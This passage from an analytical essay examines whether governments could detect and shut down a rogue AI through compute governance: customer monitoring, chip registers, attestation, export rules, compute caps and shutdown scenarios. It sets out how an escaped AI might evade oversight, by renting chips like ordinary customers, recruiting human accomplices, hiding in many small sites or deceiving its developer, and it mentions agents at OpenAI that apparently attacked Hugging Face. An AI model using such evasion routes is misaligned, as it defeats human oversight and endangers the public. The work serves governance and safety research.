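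The export rule measures computing power as a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. That is low enough to cover the rogue AI, but the rule applies only to customers with links to particular countries.

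A government could try to fix the EU threshold by counting inference as well as training. But 1,000 H100s running at full speed would take 116 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By then, the AI's copies would have done between 3,000 and 10,000 years of work, so a report triggered by the threshold might come too late.

Counting chips would be quicker, because a provider knows on the first day that a customer has rented 1,000 of them. At $2 an hour for each chip, that customer will pay $17.5 million a year. The number of reports would also be manageable. Outside the five largest AI developers, just under 10 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, enough for fewer than 10,000 customers with 1,000 chips each. A threshold of 100 chips could cover nearly 100,000 customers, and both figures will rise as the world builds more hardware.

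So a law could easily put this rogue AI on a list, but officials would then have to pick it out from thousands of ordinary businesses.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use hardware differently. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them steadily busy, send data between them in characteristic patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. Six hosting providers told them that companies in the industry often measure these things already to improve their services.

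Researchers have tested the idea on more than 3,000 jobs that ran on AI chips. Their software identified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Jobs in real data centres would probably be harder to identify, because researchers ran many of the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their jobs.

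Even a perfect classifier would show only that the rogue AI was running inference, as thousands of legitimate customers do. Finding it would take software that recognises rogue AIs in particular, and no one has published any. If such software existed and was 95% accurate, it would wrongly flag about 500 of 10,000 innocent customers, and an investigator would have to work through those false alarms to find one rogue AI among them. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a shutdown.

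Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare their activities and comparing the declarations with the measurements. This seems more promising for detecting a rogue AI than classification alone, because the provider would also check whether the declared business made sense. A company that claims to run a shopping assistant, for example, should have a website, shoppers and traffic that varies with the time of day.

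Electricity use gives less information. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. At one kilowatt for each H100, the rogue AI would use 24,000 a day. A provider would notice that much power use, but could not tell from it alone whether the customer was running AI, weather simulation or financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no study of how often monitoring power would raise false alarms.

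### Registers and location checks

A chip register would track each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard, as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced kinds of chips in 2023, so registration could begin there. No worldwide register exists, but a partial one is beginning in the United States. Under the export rule of November 2026, exporters must file monthly reports on certain chips shipped to five countries, including the product, quantity, destination and final user.

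A register of who has each AI chip would make the other checks complete, because a government could use it to list the companies that ought to be monitoring their customers. No government can do this now, since nobody outside the industry knows where most AI chips are. The register would not detect a rogue AI itself, because it would not record what the chips are doing.

Location verification would show whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. If the signals travel at the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

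To prevent smuggling, Nvidia will require some cloud providers outside the United States to track the location of its chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Tracking would help against a rogue AI whose accomplices had diverted chips to an unknown building, but not against one renting chips in an ordinary data centre, because those chips would be in their expected location.

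### What the chip itself could report

Hardware attestation could give providers some of the information they lack. A protected part of the chip checks which software is running and signs a statement about it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer can then prove a fact about its work, such as which model it is running, without showing the provider anything else.

How much monitoring would help depends on where the rogue AI came from. If it was a private model that had escaped from its developer, a provider could detect it by identifying the model, because no other customer has any reason to run it. If it was built on Kimi K3's published weights, its activity would look like that of any business legally using the same model.

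H100s already contain a basic version of this, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it does not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia has suggested its next generation will. Kimi K3 needs 18 H100s to hold its weights, so an H100-based system couldn't verify even one copy.

Some researchers want to go further and build chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence. In one design, a chip whose licence had expired would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Other monitoring schemes can stop a rogue AI only after somebody notices it, but under this one the AI would need permission to continue. An AI working inside a licensed company would still have that permission, so the design would help mainly against stolen or hidden chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and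 that it would take another four years before enough data centres had the chips.

### Accounting for a whole data centre

Baker and colleagues wrote for governments that do not trust each other, but one of their methods could help to find an AI hiding inside its own developer. Inspectors would ask a data centre to declare all its computing jobs. They would then use sensors to estimate how much computing the data centre had done, and check that the declared jobs added up to that total. Any shortfall would mean that the data centre had run undeclared jobs. The sensors would be outside the chips, so data centres could add them to hardware they already own.

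The accuracy of the sensors would limit what inspectors could find. If they could estimate a data centre's total computing use to within 1%, a rogue AI using 1,000 of its 100,000 chips could go unnoticed within the margin of error. The method would also have missed OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI had started every run itself and would have declared them all. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips for several months, and warn that people could probably get round the technical layers until there has been much more research.

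Their other three layers rely on people and need little preparation: protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These could help even against an AI that has no staff of its own, because an AI inside a company works alongside people. A team at OpenAI noticed some messages from the company's agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a good system for passing on such observations might have helped more than another sensor.

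### The law in December 2026

The United States came close to requiring customer checks in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for American hosting providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued final rules. Heim and colleagues had wanted the checks to cover domestic customers too.

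The most important American rule on rented compute is now an export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released it in November 2026 to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy (BIS 2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company from China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, and that the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips.

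In practice, this makes suppliers ask data centres about their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that if a data centre refuses to answer, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule concerns where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so it does not single out rogue AIs. It could still expose one by accident, because a data centre that tried to identify the real owner of a large account might discover that the account had no owner.

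The rule took effect on 19 November but may change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and the rule's legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. BIS now claims that the restriction has existed since 2023, which may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

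That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track their chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached forbidden users. The Standard reports that several lawmakers hoped to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let hosting providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

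The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for powerful models on their developers, who must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents if a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. EU law also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic. At one kilowatt per H100, this would cover any site with about 500 or more H100s. The reports are for environmental purposes and give figures for a whole site, so they would not show an unusual customer.

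None of these American or European rules for hosting providers mentions an AI acting on its own behalf, though some laws for AI developers do. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that large developers have to address, but it does not require hosting providers to look for such a model.

### Privacy and cost

Monitoring could expose personal information and trade secrets, and providers sometimes compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents hardware to Anthropic and develops its own models. Proponents usually reply that providers can monitor a great deal using billing records, and that the checks would apply only to very large customers. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

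That safeguard conflicts with the search for a rogue AI only if the AI is small. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s is hardly a private individual, so a government could monitor customers of that size without affecting ordinary people. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on three machines would cost about $420,000 a year, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch universities and small companies. Monitoring at that level would be far more intrusive, and any AI it found might be able to do little research anyway.

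Checking fewer than 10,000 large customers would be cheap for an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest, but checking every customer would be expensive. The November export rule is 132 pages long, and suppliers must now keep records of their customers' customers. Heim and colleagues argue that working through hosting providers keeps the burden of regulation down, because each provider typically serves several AI companies.

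### Providers outside the system

Customers can move to a country with weaker rules, and a company that owns its chips has no outside provider to check on it. Heim and colleagues therefore say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and that companies using their own data centres should have the same duties as providers. The scholar Milton Mueller doubts that any such scheme could work. He argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governments could not control it without controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

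This is a strong objection to a system that has to catch every rogue AI. It is weaker if the aim is to keep a rogue AI from growing, because even partial monitoring leaves fewer places where it can rent thousands of chips. Governments also have some influence outside their borders. The United States can attach conditions to American chips wherever they go, as it did in November, but it can't do this for data centres that use Chinese chips.

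### Who would control the switch

A government that could see and cut off the world's AI hardware would have enormous power. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse it, and large AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors. A few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, could use remote off-switches to disable another country's data centres, whereas nuclear inspectors have no comparable power over reactors. Countries that import their chips would therefore have particular reason to object to the switches.

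Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring system to enforce rules. Other researchers have proposed that certain chips should operate only if a majority of governments agree. These arrangements would make abuse harder, but they could slow the response to a rogue AI. The delay matters less if remote switches are only a last resort, because a provider that discovers an account with no real owner can suspend it under its own terms of service without asking any government.

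## How long limits on compute would hold

A limit on compute works only while dangerous AI needs more compute than the limit allows. That need is falling because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A threshold that would catch every dangerous project this year may therefore miss some in a few years.

### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress includes better model designs, training procedures and training data. If it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, and a model takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, an equally capable model will take 10²⁵ FLOP in two years.

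Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window*, but they do not all measure the same thing. The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from later stages such as training for reasoning. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 6-fold, but this figure is very uncertain. In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match what another model can already do. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers.

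Catch-up progress is the more relevant measure for a cap that has to stop latecomers from reproducing a dangerous model. But progress might slow a lot if governments restricted AI research. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes it would then continue at a factor of 1.5 a year, a figure based on correspondence with the people who drafted the strictest treaty proposal. Nobody has measured this rate, because no such restrictions exist.

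The time until a capability comes within a cap is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold to reach the cap. If it falls threefold each year, that takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or 4.2 years. The table includes the same calculation for a leading model of 2026.

| Yearly improvement | Source | From 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ | From 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁴ |
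|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Rahman's assumption under research limits | 11.4 years | 17.7 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 6 times | Epoch AI | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 16 times | Scher, low end | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | Scher, high end | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |

The same arithmetic applies to a rogue AI trying to train a successor. At 35% of full speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so they would need nearly 120 years to train a leading model of 2026. If training methods became 3 times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in one year after 4.3 years of progress. If efficiency rose 60-fold each year, that would take only 1.2 years of progress. The world's best models would have improved in the meantime, so the rogue AI would still be behind, but it could train something dangerous.

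The compute requirement could fall faster or more slowly than these averages suggest. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and another jump like that might come with little warning. But the requirement may fall more slowly for someone with a small cluster, since past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. The starting point is also a guess, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model today.

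### Lowering the limit to keep up

Governments could lower a cap on compute as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and use a broad set of capability tests to decide by how much. The panel would lower the cap when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. It would leave a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Commission can already change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

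A lower limit would be difficult to enforce. If inspectors began by monitoring every cluster of more than 16 H100s and had to cut that threshold threefold each year, they would be monitoring single chips after two and a half years. If they had to cut it 60-fold each year, they would reach that point in eight months. They would then have to monitor gaming cards too.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping registered chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to registered sites, and finding hidden sites. A lower limit makes all three more expensive, but only the search for hidden sites becomes impractical. However few chips a registered site has, inspectors can always cut the power if they can't tell what the chips are doing. New chips can still be tracked because they come from a handful of factories.

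A hidden site, by contrast, becomes harder to recognise as it shrinks. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers that look out of place beside a building that small. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, although four is a very small sample. If better methods cut the number of chips a project needs by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today, and that satellites could find, might need only 100 in one to four years and become nearly invisible.

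A government that tracked every new AI chip from the factory would need to search for hidden ones only once, when tracking began. Any chips it missed would typically wear out within a few years, but there might be many of them at first. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced as many as they could.

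### The strictest proposal

Four of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include a cap on training compute. Two of them, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly less than the leading models of 2026 take. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set it at 10²⁵. The lowest cap, 10²⁴, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI. The United States and China would lead it, and its training rules are as follows:

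| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the compute that the cap allows, and a leading model of 2026 takes 1,300 times the cap. The drafters set the cap low because they could not say how much compute was dangerous and wanted to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

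Within 120 days, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Running at half of full speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. The limit on clusters therefore supports the limit on training, because somebody with an unmonitored cluster would have to run it for years to reach the banned level.

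The draft treaty also restricts research, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only compute were capped. Member states would have to monitor or ban work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training over unmonitored sites, or designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, would be exempt. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

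The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, so monitoring most of them is conceivable. But millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and the drafters acknowledge that only a few of them, using ordinary computers, might be needed to develop a new approach. A rogue AI would be even harder to restrain this way, because it could do the research itself and would have no employer to question. Barnett accepts that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate their work.

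### A memory limit and a side effect

Rahman examined whether a developer could break such a treaty by training one model across many small sites. Rahman estimated that sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each could together exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware. The hardware to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only as good as one trained normally with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger figures are rough because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 sites to networks of thousands.

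The memory limit is needed because each site in the simplest kind of distributed training has to hold the whole model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. Some chips have much more memory than an H100 for the same speed, so a limit on speed alone would allow sites with three times as much memory. A violator could train a small model for longer or divide a larger one among sites, but either would waste compute. Rahman recommends combining the memory limit with chip registers and rewards for whistleblowers. Registers are especially useful because scattered training needs more chips in total.

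Slowing research has an awkward side effect. A developer gains nothing from a very long training run if a rival can start later, with better chips, better methods and more money, and finish first. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work for the longest run worth attempting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

The growth rates are continuous, so tripling each year counts as 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The result is about four and a half months at current rates, and would be about two years under the treaty's restrictions. The restrictions would thus keep a cap useful for longer, but they would also make slow, secret training more worthwhile, which would suit a rogue AI that had few chips and was willing to wait.

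### Which tools exist

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of the tools a halt would need. It finds no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. Moving chips into declared data centres and defining forbidden research would take significant work. Controls on consumer hardware get the lowest rating, as do most chip-level mechanisms, meaning they lack even working prototypes. Most of the plans it assesses depend on at least some tools with that rating.

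One plan that needs much less technology is for governments to stop the production of new AI chips. Rivals could check this by watching the few dozen factories that make them, without seeing what existing chips were doing. The plan assumes that dangerous AI will take more hardware than the world has now. It would not affect an AI that could do its research on 1,000 H100s, because the chips that AI needs have already been sold.

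### How governments could lose the option

The loss of control over compute might come gradually, from developments that each seem tolerable. Barnett identifies 15 such developments and judges how easily governments could undo each one. The table gives some examples.

| Area | Development | Could governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips spread to many owners and countries | With difficulty |
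| Training limits | Distributed training makes small clusters sufficient | With difficulty |
| Training limits | Better algorithms lower the compute needed | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A company trains or releases one | Almost impossible |
| Politics | States refuse inspections | Yes |

Many of these problems make others worse. For example, the more untracked chips there are, the more a better algorithm helps their owners. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand, which could make the ban less effective.

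Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, as those that could cause a catastrophe themselves, do much of the work of building a model that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, even small clusters matter. Governments may not recognise when this happens, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act early. They could require location tracking in new chips, keep chip production concentrated, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps cost much less than a halt. But his analysis doesn't estimate how likely each development is or when it might happen, so it is a better guide to what could go wrong than to how much time is left.

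### Preventing training and denying inference

A government can try to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, or it can try to deny an existing model the compute it needs to run. The strictest proposals rely mainly on preventing training. But the argument for containing a rogue AI by controlling data centres depends on denying it compute, because an AI that has escaped has already been trained.

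The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, and its inspectors would check that chips in declared data centres were not being used for forbidden training. A rogue AI that did its research by inference would pass that check. It could also use clusters below the monitoring limit. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can run 160 to 480 copies of a model with 1,000 GB of weights and 100 billion active parameters. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights are slightly too large for such a cluster, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro would fit. Sixty of these clusters would give the AI nearly 1,000 chips. The treaty would count them as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

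The drafters made this choice deliberately, saying that controls on inference would be more invasive and that governments should halt training before such controls become necessary. In 2025 they thought the models of the time did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by being run. That is less clear now that Anthropic reports AI doing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision.

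If governments had to restrict inference, they could look for forbidden work or allow chips to run only approved models. A list of approved models would block an escaped private model but not a rogue AI built on approved weights. The restriction would also have to cover small clusters.

Limits on inference might expire sooner than limits on training. The rates of 3 to 60 times a year describe training, but the hardware needed to run a model with a given ability is also shrinking. By Epoch AI's measure, models that fit on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the world's best in 2025. Even if the true lag were two years, a plan to deny a particular ability to anyone without a data centre would fail well before the 4.2 years that a training cap lasts in the example that uses a rate of 3 times a year.

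### Objections to strict limits

The treaty's drafters admit that its strict limits would mean giving up useful AI abilities, end the United States' lead in the field, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The halt might last for decades. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were being misused, the owners would have to switch them off, and ordinary users would lose the services those chips provided.

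The drafters reply that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks, and that people could keep using most existing AI. The first point is convincing only to someone who accepts a risk of roughly that size. The drafters cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but a majority did not. The main papers in favour of strict limits also don't support one another independently, because the draft treaty, Rahman's study and both of Barnett's papers all come from MIRI, whose founder argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

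Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters reply that superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people at a single company. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and control by several countries.

States have weak incentives to accept inspection. Each would like its rivals to stop while it carries on, and stopping alone achieves little. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

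That is a real precedent, but AI would be harder to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, which are large, while a chip looks the same whether it is running a permitted model or training a forbidden one. Under an earlier missile treaty, inspectors had to stay outside the former factories they continuously monitored, whereas inspectors of AI chips would initially need access to the hardware itself. The draft treaty also requires every member of its governing council to approve a surprise inspection. The council would begin with the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, though each would still have its own intelligence services. Supporters expect leaders to accept more once they understand the danger. They may be right, but the plan would then work only after the hardest political problem had been solved.

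Another objection is that giving more people access to stronger AI would be a better defence than limits. Hospitals, banks and small software projects have to protect themselves, and they can do it better with good models. A cap would hold back defenders who obeyed it, but not a rogue AI or a secret project.

Lennart Heim takes a related position but relies more on large organisations than on wide access. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours from the time of GPT-4, he treats limits on compute as a way to gain time. Once home computers could train dangerous models, safety would depend on governments and large companies having better models. The interview's introduction puts that a decade or two away. An RTX 4090 running for a year at 35% of full speed performs about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a leading model of 2026 takes 1.4 million times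 as much to train. If progress narrowed that gap by a factor of 3 each year, closing it would take about 13 years, and at a factor of 6 about 8 years. Both estimates assume that progress continues that far and that the model can fit on the card. Heim and Wiblin think that a standoff between AIs too fast for people to follow may be the best option by then, though neither finds it reassuring.

The treaty's drafters argue against relying on defence, arguing that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get strong AI before defenders have repaired every weakness. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but they do not show that a cap would leave defenders better off.

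How much a cap would weaken defenders depends on what it restricts. Under the draft treaty, they could still run existing models on millions of chips, so they would keep their advantage in numbers over a rogue AI with a thousand chips, but they could no longer train a better model than the rogue AI's. That would matter most if the AI had escaped from a leading laboratory shortly before the cap took effect, or if it kept improving its own methods after everyone else had stopped.

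## What happens after detection

The fourth premise of the compute argument is that the people who run data centres can stop a rogue AI as well as detect it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky suggests that if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, which would drastically reduce the number of AIs. He therefore expects hostile AIs to look first for an "AI headquarters", a site where they can run servers, do research and build equipment without anyone switching them off.

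### Finding a site safe from shutdown

Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit people through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy property. The site would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might see nothing wrong with it. This is plausible, because a provider that checks its customers' identities is looking for accounts with no real person behind them, and an accomplice is a real person. But accomplices can also reveal the scheme, and a growing site needs more of them.

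The AIs might instead stay on their developer's servers and pretend to be doing useful work. This works only until the developer discovers the deception, and METR's 2026 study found that models were bad at judging which hiding strategies would succeed. Such deception is more useful for preparing to move elsewhere than for lasting protection.

Karnofsky also thinks that a huge population of AIs could run in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, but this is doubtful for the hundreds of millions of copies he has in mind. At 10 to 30 copies per chip, 300 million copies would need 10 to 30 million H100s and at least 10 gigawatts of electricity, and an underground site would still have to get rid of the heat. A one-megawatt site with 1,000 chips would be far easier to hide but would run only 10,000 to 30,000 copies.

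Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. But the AIs would need a safe site to develop those weapons. Until the weapons were ready, they would have to rely on secrecy, or on people being unsure how dangerous they were. Small countries also usually have their own power stations, whereas an AI that depended on the public grid could lose its electricity without anyone attacking it.

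Much of Karnofsky's argument depends on his assumption that AIs around the world, including the ones that people use for defence, would cooperate with the headquarters. People could shut down any AI they caught helping the headquarters, but they would then lose the work it did for them, and the headquarters might end up with more usable resources than people had. If only one company's models were hostile, people could switch to another company's models and lose much less.

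He also considers a world that allows human-level AI only a tiny share of its hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised him, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies, then expand while posing as a group of people renting computers for financial trading. Strict limits on AI have this drawback because they would leave many chips that a rogue AI could use more profitably than their owners do. Inspectors could reduce the danger by watching those chips. In late 2026, fewer chips are available to such an AI, since paying customers are using most of the chips for rent.

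### A rogue AI in a few large data centres

Suppose investigators know that a rogue AI is running in three large data centres. The hosting providers could suspend its accounts or disconnect its machines within minutes. If a provider refused or had lost control of its systems, the authorities could cut off the electricity, though they would also have to shut down the backup generators that many data centres have.

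Deciding to act could take much longer, as it did at OpenAI before the company stopped its agents' tests in July. A provider asked to switch off one of its largest customers would probably want good evidence first.

The harm that a shutdown does to everyone else depends on how precisely investigators can locate the AI. Other customers need not lose anything if it is confined to one account, but the whole site may have to be shut down if it might be anywhere in the building. At $2 per chip per hour, a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of Amazon's Project Rainier, would lose $1 million in rent every hour, and its customers could lose far more. Hospitals and banks run most of their essential systems on ordinary servers, sometimes in the same data centres as AI chips. Operators could keep those systems running by switching off only the AI chips, if the AI had not also got into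 the ordinary servers.

Armed forces might object to a shutdown too. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that American forces used AI in Operation Epic Fury to do in seconds what had once taken hours or days. They struck more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. A government fighting such a campaign would be reluctant to turn off data centres its forces relied on, even for a day.

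Armed forces may prepare to lose data centres anyway, because an enemy could put them out of action. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls it plausible that states will target each other's data centres with missiles, cyberattacks or interference in supply chains, or by stirring up local anger about the electricity and water the sites use. A military with spare capacity elsewhere could cope better with an emergency shutdown. But if the rogue AI were inside the military's own systems, that spare capacity would give it more places to run.

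The hardest case is a large data centre in a country that will not act. Other states could attack it, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that a state might fire missiles at the wrong data centre if it was wrong about where a rival kept its most advanced AI.

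Both papers are about states competing to build superintelligence, each of which wants to protect its own project. A government has much less reason to protect an AI that nobody controls, so a warning from abroad might be enough. The risk of war would return if the government thought it could still use the AI or suspected the warning was a trick.

### How long strikes would delay a state

A model published in 2026 estimates how long military strikes on AI infrastructure would delay the United States or China in building superintelligence. It forecasts when a country would reach the "effective compute" needed for a milestone, a measure that counts both the operations performed and the gains from better algorithms. It then removes chips or chip factories from the forecast and calculates the delay, assuming the attacked country keeps building at the planned pace.

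Destroying 50 to 90% of a country's existing AI chips made very little difference, because so many new ones were on the way. For example, a country whose stock will triple in a year will add twice as many chips as it has today. If it loses 90% of today's chips, it will still have 2.1 times today's total a year later, compared with three times without the attack.

At best, attacks on chip factories caused a delay nearly ten times as long, but they worked best early on, when there would be little evidence that an attack was necessary. Attacking both chips and factories stayed effective for longer, and also destroying 90% of new chips every month was most effective. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, and the defending government could make up for much of the damage by giving 90%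 of the surviving compute to its leading laboratory.

These delays do not apply directly to a rogue AI, which would find it harder than a state to replace lost chips. A state's factories and companies keep supplying it, whereas an AI in hiding has to buy, rent or steal each replacement. If it loses 900 of its 1,000 chips, it has 100 until it can get more, however many the rest of the world is making.

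A rogue AI is less vulnerable in another respect, because the strikes are meant to delay the training of a powerful system and it has already been trained. Destroying its chips does not destroy copies of its weights, or anything it has learned, that are stored at other sites. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the chips it had left. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that such improvements will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing AI, and concludes that sabotage could slow progress but not stop it permanently.

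### A rogue AI in a hundred rooms

If the AI has 10,000 H100s in a hundred separate rooms, no single operator can stop it. It is also unclear who would lead the search. The forum post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* argues that police cybercrime units must be part of the answer, because an AI would most naturally commit crimes online. But it adds that a rogue AI might earn its money legally, by freelancing or selling software, which would be much harder to detect. Police usually start with a complaint, and clients who receive good work have no reason to make one.

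Closing one room would harm few other people, but finding every room could take months or years and involve many countries. How many survived would depend on whether finding one room led investigators to others. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance of finding any given room each month, the AI opens no new ones, and finding one room exposes every room linked to it.

| Rooms in each linked group | Chance that a group lasts a year | Rooms expected to remain, out of 100 | Chance that at least one room remains |
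|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 8 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | Almost none | 0.003% |

The 10% figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend much on it. Eliminating the AI within a year is almost impossible if the rooms are independent, and almost certain if they work together in groups of ten.

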